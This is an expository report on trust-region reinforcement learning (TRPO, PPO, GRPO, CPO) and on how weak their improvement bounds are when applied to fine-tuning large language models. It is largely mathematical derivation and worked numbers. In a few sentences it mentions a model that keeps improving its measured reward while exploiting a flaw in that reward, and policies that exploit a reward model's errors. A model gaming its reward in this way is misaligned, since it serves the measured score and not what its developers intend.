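# Trust-region guarantees and the fine-tuning of large language models

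## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, its actions receive a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Trust-region methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that make these adjustments in steps small enough that data collected before each step still predict its effect. Researchers developed them on simulated robots and video games, and proved that expected reward cannot fall if a step is small enough. Developers now use descendants of these algorithms on large language models, where any damage from a training step is much more serious than it was in a simulated robot.

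A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a vast body of writing, so the resulting model continues text but does not particularly tend to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

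Post-training means all the training after pretraining. The model usually learns to imitate examples of good answers first, and then goes through reinforcement learning. The reward comes either from a reward model, a second network that developers have fitted to people's choices between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training maximises this measured reward, which only approximates the intended outcome, meaning what the developers want.

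### One iteration of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives figures for one turn of the loop. The inference software (the program that runs the model to produce text) takes a set of questions and samples sixteen responses to each, for a total of 8,192 responses of up to 32,768 tokens each. A grader scores every response. The training software turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than expected for that question. It then splits the responses at random into sixteen minibatches of 512. For each minibatch in turn, it changes the model's weights a little to make tokens from responses with a positive advantage more probable and those from the other responses less probable. After the sixteenth update, the inference software loads the new weights and the loop starts again.

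The first of those sixteen updates uses text generated by the current weights. The last uses the same text, but the weights have changed fifteen times by then, so the text came from a slightly different model than the one being updated. The model that generated the text is called the rollout policy. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the rollout policy for its samples to remain usable in training.

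### Policies, ratios and distances

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model the action is the next token, and the situation $s_t$ consists of the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. A response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a chain of $T$ choices, and its probability is the product of theirs:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rollout policy and $\pi$ is the new policy that an update would produce. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average score $R(y)$ over responses that $\pi$ would generate. In robot training, reward often comes at each step, with later reward discounted so that it counts for less. Lambert explains that a language model's whole response usually gets one score, with no discount. In the general theory, the advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it,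 minus the expected reward when the policy chooses as usual.

Measuring the expected reward of $\pi$ directly would mean generating fresh responses for every candidate. The shortcut is to reweight the old ones. The importance ratio $r_t=\pi(y_t\mid s_t)/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the factor by which a sampled token has become more or less likely. With it, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the surrogate objective for a language model as

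$$L_\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}(r_t-1)\Big]$$

This is zero when the two policies agree, and it rises as tokens in well-scored responses gain probability. (Practical code puts the advantage in place of $R(y)$, which makes the estimate less noisy, and drops the $-1$, which has no effect on the gradient.)

The surrogate estimates the gain in reward, but it doesn't account for how changing an early token alters which continuations come up later. The old samples contain only the continuations that $\mu$ used to reach. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper that introduced TRPO, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note that the surrogate matches the true expected reward to first order, meaning that the two have the same value and slope at the starting point. This determines the direction of a small step but not how long it can be. To account for step length, the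 improvement theorems subtract from the surrogate gain a term that grows with the distance between $\mu$ and $\pi$.

This report uses two measures of the distance between probability distributions. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For distributions over tokens, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability, and it ranges from 0 to 1. KL divergence, $\sum P\log(P/Q)$, is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, measured in nats. It is zero for equal distributions, has no upper limit, and depends on which distribution comes first. Qi and colleagues give two example changes in a token's probability. If a vocabulary held only "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" changed in each of these ways, the distances would be as follows.

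| Probability of "yes" | Ratio for "yes" | Ratio for "no" | TV | KL, old to new | KL, new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |

The first change shifts nearly a fifth of the total probability, even though the ratio for "yes" stays fairly close to 1. The second multiplies a probability by a hundred but hardly moves the distribution. TV is half the average of $|r_t-1|$ over tokens drawn from $\mu$, but the value for a single sampled token can be very far from that average.

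### The PPO and GRPO objectives

TRPO maximises the surrogate under an explicit limit on the average KL divergence from the old policy, a calculation that scales badly to large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put a cheaper device in its place. Their method, PPO, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

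where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearer end of it. With their suggested $\epsilon$ of 0.2 the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Raising its probability raises the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2; beyond that the objective is flat, and the token contributes no gradient. For a negative advantage the flat part lies below 0.8. In the other direction clipping does nothing: if an update has accidentally made a good token rarer, the full gradient remains available to bring it back.

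Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further outside the interval, but it doesn't limit the ratio. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can still push a ratio well past 1.2. Whether clipping takes effect also depends on which token the software sampled. In the first row of the table, the same policy change gives "yes" a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the interval, and "no" a ratio of 20, which triggers the clip if "no" was sampled with a positive advantage.

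Clipping was meant to allow several passes of training on each batch of samples. Without it, repeated passes often led to destructively large updates. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same surrogate objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, though the average is negative only because of one task, half-cheetah running.

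To compute advantages, PPO needs an estimate of the reward to expect at each token. It normally comes from a value function, a second network typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without that network. The software samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses their average score as the expectation:

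$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this same value. If four answers out of sixteen are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each token in the right answers has an advantage of about 1.7 and each token in the wrong ones about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The whole objective is

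$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}\Big]$$

The clipped part comes from PPO. The last term, with its coefficient $\beta$ and additional model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, has a different purpose, but people often confuse the two.

### The step constraint and the reference penalty

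TRPO's KL limit and PPO's clipping both measure distance from the rollout policy, which is replaced at every iteration, so the constraint moves with the model. It is meant to keep the surrogate objective accurate over one batch of samples, and it does not prevent the policy from moving far in one direction over many iterations. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per iteration without leaving the clipping interval. At that rate, a token that starts at a probability of 0.0001 passes 0.5 at the 47th iteration.

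The reference penalty measures distance from a fixed model, usually the one with which reinforcement learning began. The idea is older than PPO. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) rewarded a melody-writing network for obeying rules of music theory and penalized its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. They did not expect hand-written rewards to be complete, and wanted to preserve what the network had learned from real music. They noted that an earlier method had used a similar penalty, but measured from the previous iteration's policy. That penalty constrains the size of each step rather than the total distance from the original model, though the mathematics can be nearly the same.

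Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied such a penalty to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and optimised it with PPO, which combined both restraints. They subtracted $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\rho(y\mid x))$ from the reward, where $\rho$ is the original model. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy from moving far outside the range in which the reward model is valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still justifies the penalty by the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

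However, the KL penalty does not limit how far the model can move, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen target. Developers also choose very different values of $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to just over 0.5, the log-ratio is about 8.6, so a coefficient of 0.001 in Ziegler and colleagues' formula would subtract less than 0.01 from the reward.

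In current practice, either restraint may be weak or absent. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models switch off the reference penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run that kept the penalty but replaced the supposedly fixed reference with the latest policy every 400 updates, or every 25 turns of the loop. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every ratio is then 1, apart from small discrepancies between training and inference software. According to Lambert, language-model developers often make only that one update per batch. However, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes sixteen, and Tülu 3 made four for its smaller models and one for its largest.

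The clipping parameter in *DeepSeek-R1* was 10, so the formula above gives an interval from −9 to 11. The ratio is never negative, so the lower bound has no effect, and a token can become eleven times as likely before clipping begins. The paper's reason for this loose setting is that a lower value can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may make training unstable.

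### What a guarantee would have to deliver

In the abstract of the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe a procedure with "guaranteed monotonic improvement". Improvement there means a rise in average measured reward, so the model can still get worse in other respects that matter. For example, a model can improve in this sense at every step while exploiting a flaw in its reward, or while answering a thousand prompts slightly better and one disastrously.

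A theorem of this kind can support a claim about the safety of a real model only if its condition holds in the training run. This is doubtful for TRPO, because its theorem concerns the largest distance in any situation, while the practical algorithm limits the average. The bound also has to be small enough to exclude something. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a proof that expected reward will fall by no more than 4 is correct but vacuous, since it could never fall by more than 1. Even a tight bound whose condition has been checked helps only if safety depends on what it measures, which is the change in the training reward, averaged over the training prompts, since the previous iteration.

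## The theorems that promise steady improvement

The proofs of the improvement theorems start from an exact formula for the difference in reward between two policies. They then replace the one part of the formula that cannot be estimated from old samples, and bound the resulting error.

### An exact formula for the gain

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$. With discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value. Let $V_\mu(s)$ be the expected reward from situation $s$ onwards when the rollout policy $\mu$ chooses every action. The advantage $A_\mu(s_t,a_t)$ is then the average of

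$$R_t+\gamma V_\mu(s_{t+1})-V_\mu(s_t)$$

which is the reward at this step, plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. If we add up these terms along a whole run, with discounting, every value except the first cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus $V_\mu(s_0)$. Averaging over runs of the new policy $\pi$ gives

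$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the performance difference identity, a lemma in Kakade and Langford (2002), *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It involves no approximation. For example, suppose a language model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and there is no discount. The advantages of the tokens add up to 0.75 in any right answer and −0.25 in any wrong one. If a new policy is right 30% of the time, these sums average 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.05 over its answers, which is exactly the gain in expected score from 0.25 to 0.30.

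The difficulty is that the average runs over responses from $\pi$, while the samples came from $\mu$. Grouping the sum by situation separates what the samples contain from what they lack:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\bar A(s),\qquad \bar A(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A_\mu(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ under the new policy, with later visits discounted, and $\bar A(s)$ is the average advantage of the new policy's choices there. We can estimate $\bar A(s)$ from old samples using importance ratios, but no comparable method is practical for $d_\pi(s)$, so the surrogate objective $L_\mu(\pi)$ uses the old visit counts $d_\mu(s)$ instead.

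This substitution leaves the slope at the starting point unchanged. When $\pi=\mu$, $\bar A(s)$ is zero in every situation, because a policy's own choices are on average exactly as good as expected. By the product rule, the slope of $d_\pi(s)\bar A(s)$ is the slope of $d_\pi(s)$ times $\bar A(s)$, plus $d_\pi(s)$ times the slope of $\bar A(s)$. The first term, which contains the change in visits, is therefore zero. Changes in visits matter only at second order, as a small change in $d_\pi(s)$ times a small $\bar A(s)$.

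### Mixing a new policy into the old one

Kakade and Langford were looking for an alternative to methods that switch at once to the apparently best action in every situation. If the value estimates behind such a switch are wrong by up to some amount, the reward can fall by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount, or 198 times for $\gamma=0.99$. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, instead follows the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step and a candidate policy with probability $\alpha$. In the slightly weakened form that Schulman and colleagues give in the TRPO paper, the bound for this mixture is

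$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any situation. The surrogate gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$. So if the candidate has a positive average advantage over the situations that the old policy visits, some small $\alpha$ is certain to give an improvement.

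The mixing weight $\alpha$ may have to be very small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, we rescale total reward to the same range, and the candidate's average advantage on this scale is 0.1, which is large. With $\gamma=0.99$, Kakade and Langford recommend $\alpha=0.00025$, so the candidate would choose one action in 4,000. The guaranteed gain in rescaled total reward is 0.00125.

Their theorem does cover sampling error. The algorithm estimates the candidate's advantage from fresh runs and stops if the estimate is too low to be reliable evidence of a gain. With a probability the user sets in advance, every update is an improvement. But the number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of possible actions, because their estimator tries actions uniformly at random. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is a factor of ten billion.

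The guarantee also covers only the average reward from the situations in which the algorithm starts its runs. The user chooses these situations, which are usually more varied than those the policy will face in use. Kakade and Langford concluded that, in general, not every update can also improve the average over the situations of actual interest.

### TRPO's theorem

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since every update adds another network to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies. Let $\alpha$ now be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, in whichever situation it is largest, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation. Then

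$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

One of their two proofs imagines running both policies on the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible. They then disagree at any given step with probability at most $\alpha$. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same situations, and the surrogate makes no error. The chance that they have disagreed before step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Once they have, they may be in different situations, but the average advantage $\bar A$ is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in size in either one, so the error at that step is at most $4\alpha\epsilon$. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps with discounting gives

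$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,4\alpha\epsilon\big(1-(1-\alpha)^t\big)=\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}$$

Replacing the second bracket in the denominator with the smaller number $1-\gamma$ gives the theorem's penalty. The penalty contains $\alpha$ twice because an error requires two disagreements, one to reach a different situation and another to act differently there.

Squared total variation never exceeds KL divergence, so the bound also holds in the form on which TRPO rests:

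$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L_\mu(\pi)-C\,\max_s\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)(s),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Steady improvement now takes one more line. Call the right-hand side $M(\pi)$. It is zero at $\pi=\mu$, because both the surrogate gain and the KL divergence are zero there. An algorithm that picks the $\pi$ with the largest $M$ therefore ends with $M(\pi)\ge0$, since staying put was among the options. The true gain is at least $M(\pi)$, so it cannot be negative. If we repeat this from each new policy in turn, expected reward never falls. The picture is of a lower curve that touches the true one at the current policy and lies below it everywhere else. Any climb on the lower curve implies at least as large a climb on the true one. (A policy that never moves also satisfies the guarantee, which does not promise any particular rate of progress.)

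### What the constant costs

Whether the bound is useful depends on the size of $C$. In TRPO's robot experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and the KL limit was 0.01. If the largest advantage is 1, then $C=4\times0.99/0.01^2=39{,}600$, and a worst-case KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is only 100, so the bound is vacuous at that distance. Assuming a largest advantage of 1 is also favorable to the bound, since advantages could approach 100 in this setting and $C$ grows in proportion.

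The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the penalty is smaller than the surrogate gain. With a surrogate gain of 0.1, the KL divergence can be at most about 0.0000025, roughly 1/4,000 of TRPO's limit. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a divergence of 0.0000025 corresponds to moving the probability of one action from 0.5 to about 0.501.

Some of this comes from loose algebra, since the exact sum in the proof is much smaller than the published penalty when steps are large. But the surrogate gain is also bounded, because $\bar A$ cannot exceed $2\alpha\epsilon$ in any situation. Here are the three quantities for the same example, with $\alpha^2$ set equal to the KL divergence.

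| Worst-case KL | $\alpha$ | Penalty in the theorem | Penalty from the exact sum | Largest possible surrogate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 396 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.20 |

With the exact sum, the bound rules out a total loss from a step at TRPO's limit, but it still cannot guarantee any improvement, however large the surrogate gain. It can guarantee improvement only when $\alpha$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ means moving less than about 1% of probability in the state where the policy changes most. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this threshold approaches zero and $C$ grows without limit, so language-model training, which usually has no discount, needs bounds in terms of response length instead.

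### From the theorem to the program

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps", and their practical algorithm departs from the proof in five places.

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) replaced the penalty with a constraint. With a penalty, the size of the step depends on how much there is to gain. TRPO instead first tries the longest step that the KL limit permits, and shortens it only if the surrogate fails to rise or the step turns out to exceed the limit. An update with almost nothing to gain can therefore move the policy as far as a very promising one.

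They also limited the average KL divergence over situations instead of the KL divergence in the worst situation, because constraining every situation separately was impractical. They call this a "heuristic approximation". With an average limit of 0.01, a situation that accounts for one visit in a thousand can have a KL divergence of nearly 10. They could compare the two versions only on balancing a pole on a cart, with a six-parameter policy. Learning was somewhat slower with the worst-case constraint, and they concluded that the two constraints had similar effects. This is fair evidence about learning speed on an easy task, but it is little evidence about what happens in rare situations.

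The proof assumes that the advantages are known exactly, but the program estimates them. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" acknowledges this: "Our theory ignores estimation error for the advantage function." It adds that Kakade and Langford's treatment of the error would carry over. The program also replaces expectations with averages over a batch, which contained between 50,000 and a million simulated steps in the robot tasks. A situation that does not occur in the batch contributes nothing to the objective or the constraint, so the constraint limits the policy's behaviour there only through weights shared with situations that do occur.

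Finally, TRPO does not solve the constrained problem exactly. It treats the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic to find an approximate direction, then shrinks the step until the sampled surrogate and sampled KL divergence are both acceptable. Without this test, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". Some of TRPO's protection against collapse therefore came from a check that is not part of the theorem. In its abstract, "Trust Region Policy Optimization" claims guaranteed improvement only for the theoretical procedure and says that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

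Trust-region methods in other fields of optimisation usually test each step before accepting it, and *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and Wen, 2019) adds such a test to TRPO. After each trial step, the method divides the actual gain in reward by the gain that the surrogate predicted. If the ratio is too low, it rejects the step and shrinks the trust region, and if the ratio is high, it enlarges the region. The method thus uses a measurement in place of a worst-case constant. The proof of steady improvement covers the deterministic version, which uses exact expected rewards. In practice, the method estimates these from samples and loosens the test to allow for the estimated noise.

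### Clipping as a lower bound

PPO drops the constraint too. Schulman and colleagues describe its clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. The function $M$ in TRPO's proof is a lower bound on the true gain, but PPO's clipped objective may not be, because the surrogate can be higher than the true gain.

An update can raise the clipped objective but lower the true expected score, even when there is no sampling error and every importance ratio is within the permitted interval. Suppose that a response has two tokens, each either "a" or "b", and that the model picks "b" with probability 0.1 each time. A response with one "b" scores 1, one with none scores 0, and one with two scores −7.5, as might happen if two steps were useful separately but harmful together. Now an update raises the probability of "b" to 0.12 in both places. The importance ratios are 1.2 for "b" and 0.98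 for "a", so clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$ has no effect. The surrogate and the clipped objective both rise by 0.002, but the true expected score falls from 0.105 to 0.1032.

The PPO paper also tested objectives closer to the theorem, with a KL penalty in place of clipping. On the seven robot tasks where clipping averaged 0.82, these scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Their fixed coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 10, whereas the theorem's coefficient in the example above is 396 after converting from TRPO's discounted total to PPO's per-step average. So even the penalised versions were far outside the range in which the proof applies, yet they still learned well. This suggests that the worst case is rare on such tasks, but the guarantee still does not cover these versions.

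The improvement bounds hold for any two policies, however they were obtained, so a developer could measure the distance between the old and new policies after a PPO update and use it in the bounds. But PPO doesn't limit that distance in advance, because clipping reduces the incentive to change the probability ratio without limiting the ratio itself. The robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping "is not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

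### A bound on a stated cost

The results so far all concern reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) adds costs. The designer specifies a cost function, such as 1 for every step a robot spends in an unsafe area, and a limit $d$ on the expected discounted total cost. Each update of the paper's algorithm, CPO, maximises the surrogate for reward while keeping the KL divergence within a limit $\delta$ and the surrogate for cost below $d$.

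The theory behind CPO also repairs one of TRPO's departures from its proof. Achiam and colleagues derived an improvement bound in which the distance is an average over the situations that the old policy visits, so it fits what TRPO constrains. For an exact TRPO-style update, reward can fall by no more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

and for an exact CPO update the expected cost can exceed $d$ by no more than the same expression, with $\epsilon$ computed from the cost. This is the nearest of these theorems to a safety guarantee, because it limits a harm that the designer has named, at every update during training and not only at the end.

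Its numbers are no better. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=1$, the expression equals 1,400, although a cost of 1 per step has a discounted total of at most 100. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 still gives 140. Limiting the excess to 1 with $\epsilon=1$ would require a $\delta$ of about 0.000000005. The expression also still depends on a worst case through $\epsilon$, which is the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation. That includes situations that no sample contains, so no batch of samples can establish its value.

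The guarantee also requires the update to solve the constrained problem exactly, with true expectations. The problem must have a solution, which is certain only if the current policy already respects the limit. The cost function must capture the harm. Finally, the limit applies to the average cost, so with $d=1$, a policy may incur the maximum cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred if the other ninety-nine incur none.

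Achiam and colleagues derived an update that would keep strictly within the cost limit by subtracting a distance penalty from the reward and adding one to the cost. They set it aside because its steps might be too small. The practical version of CPO uses approximations like TRPO's, so it can exceed the limit. When it does, and no permitted step would bring the cost back within the limit, it makes an update that only reduces cost. They also built in a margin by adding to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the policy would soon enter an unsafe state.

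The CPO experiments used simulated agents that earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower region, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest tasks, the constraint cost settled almost exactly at the limit. A method that gradually adjusted a penalty during training usually met the limit in the end but exceeded it along the way. Fixed penalties were very sensitive to their coefficient. For a four-legged robot running in a circle, a coefficient of 1 produced a policy that collected reward but had an enormous constraint cost, while a coefficient of 5 produced one that never learned to collect any reward. These good results support CPO as an engineering method on those tasks, but the theorem adds little support because its bound is vacuous at ordinary settings.

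### Convergence proofs for PPO

Other theoretical results concern where PPO ends up after many updates. In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) proved that a variant of PPO reaches the best possible policy. In their simplest setting, the policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation and action, the advantages are exact, and training visits every entry infinitely often. Under these conditions each update improves the policy in every situation, which is a much stronger guarantee than TRPO's improvement on average. They also proved a convergence rate for neural networks, but only for two-layer networks that can represent the value function of any policy. The algorithm in that proof first computes a target policy and then fits the network to it, whereas PPO in practice adjusts the weights directly.

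Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, analyze a version of PPO closer to standard practice, with several shuffled passes over each batch. They call PPO's connection to TRPO "rather heuristic" and do not use it. Their key result is that the error in PPO's gradient grows at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved since sampling. From this they show that the true gradient becomes small at some point in training, down to a floor set by sampling noise and errors in the advantages. The proof requires that log-probabilities change smoothly and at a bounded rate with the weights, and that the advantage errors have a known limit. It uses a symmetric form of clipping, which also removes the gradient that would undo a harmful change. They describe all the constants as "huge" and offer the result as structural understanding.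 They leave GRPO to future work.

A guarantee of a small gradient is weak in any case, because it means only that no small change of the weights helps much. That is true at the best policy but also on a plateau. Kakade and Langford had already given an example with two situations, where learning in one reduced the share of visits to the other from one in five to about one in ten million. Average reward stayed flat for a very long time, although a better policy existed.

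Clipping does have a guarantee of steady improvement in a narrower setting. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a controller that samples its actions from a Gaussian distribution of fixed spread. The paper proves that the objective never falls as long as the clipped surrogate does not fall. It also proves that the gradient shrinks towards zero, provided that expectations are exact.

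Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They include the value network, which learns while the policy changes. But they assume that the average KL divergence from the rollout policy stays within a budget at every update, which one might have hoped clipping would ensure. They also assume that the value network can represent the true values and that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability. Their analysis excludes advantage normalisation, which is common in practice. They state that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO".

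Two of their terms show how far this is from a language model. The bound contains the square of the reciprocal of the minimum probability. With 100,000 possible tokens, that probability is at most 1/100,000, so the factor is at least ten billion unless a developer can verify a smaller limit on the importance ratios. In the main theorem, the term for reusing a batch starts to shrink only when the number of responses in the batch exceeds a quarter of the number possible. Ten tokens from such a vocabulary already allow $10^{50}$ responses. A second version of the theorem counts situations instead of whole responses, but for a language model every distinct beginning of a text is a separate situation, and the number of these also grows exponentially with length.

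## Improvement bounds for long generated text

TRPO's penalty is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so it is undefined without a discount ($\gamma=1$), as in most language-model training. Adding a discount would not help, because the only score arrives after the last token. With $\gamma=0.99$ per token, the score of a 4,096-token response would be multiplied by about $10^{-18}$ at the first token, so training could hardly influence how a response begins.

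The discount keeps the sum of errors finite in tasks that might never end. Generated text has a length limit, so the sum is finite without a discount, and the maximum response length $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, which was 100 in TRPO's robot tasks. The penalty contains a factor of $T^2$, and for reasoning models $T$ is in the thousands or tens of thousands.

### Why the error grows with the square of the length

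Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ again be the total variation distance between the two policies' token probabilities in the context where it is largest. (A context is the prompt plus the tokens so far.) The surrogate's error (the true gain minus the surrogate gain) comes from averaging the new policy's advantage $\bar A$ over the old policy's contexts instead of its own:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)-L_\mu(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}[\bar A(s_t)]-\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}[\bar A(s_t)]\Big)$$

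Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound each term by a product of two factors.

One factor is $|\bar A|$, which is at most $2\alpha$ times the largest absolute advantage, as in TRPO's proof. No advantage here exceeds 1 in absolute value, so $|\bar A| \le 2\alpha$.

The other factor is the drift of the contexts. Each token adds at most $\alpha$ to the distance between the texts that the two policies produce, so before token $t$ that distance is at most $(t-1)\alpha$. Two averages of the same quantity can differ by at most twice its largest size times the distance between the distributions. The error at token $t$ is therefore at most $2\cdot2\alpha\cdot(t-1)\alpha$, and summing over the response gives

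$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}4\alpha^2(t-1)=2T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

For very short texts, the bound is a reasonable estimate of the error. In the earlier two-token example, the surrogate rose by 0.002 while the true score fell by 0.0018, an error of 0.0038. The bound is proportional to the largest reward magnitude, which was 7.5 in that example. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the formula gives 0.012, about three times the actual error. At 4,096 tokens, however, the factor multiplying $\alpha^2$ is 33.5 million.

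Under Pinsker's inequality (squared total variation is at most half the KL divergence), the bound becomes $T(T-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the KL divergence in the worst context. Li and colleagues use $\delta=0.0001$ as an example. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, that corresponds to moving one probability from 0.5 to about 0.507. The error bound is then 1,677, although the reward can never change by more than 1.

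### Slower growth with length

Li and colleagues derive several smaller bounds, mostly by estimating the drift more carefully. A total variation distance cannot exceed 1, and applying this limit at every token already reduces the bound from 1,677 to 114.

Their Pinsker-Marginal bound uses the fact that KL divergence adds up along a text. Before token $t$ the accumulated divergence is at most $(t-1)\delta$, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$. At the last of 4,096 tokens this limit is 0.45, whereas adding up the per-token distances would give 29. The limit now grows with the square root of the position, and the Pinsker-Marginal bound grows with $T^{3/2}$.

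The Mixed bound uses the same value for the drift at every position, the total variation distance $D$ between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. This gives a bound of $4T\alpha D$, which grows only in proportion to $T$. Another version uses $K$, the KL divergence between the same two distributions.

The table gives the values for 4,096 tokens. The last column is the worst-case token KL at which each bound would fall to 1. For the Mixed bounds, this is the value if all the distances shrink together.

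| Bound | Formula for small distances | Value at token KL 0.0001 | Token KL at which it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)\delta$ | 1,677 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| Pinsker-Marginal | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ | 35 | $3\times10^{-6}$ |
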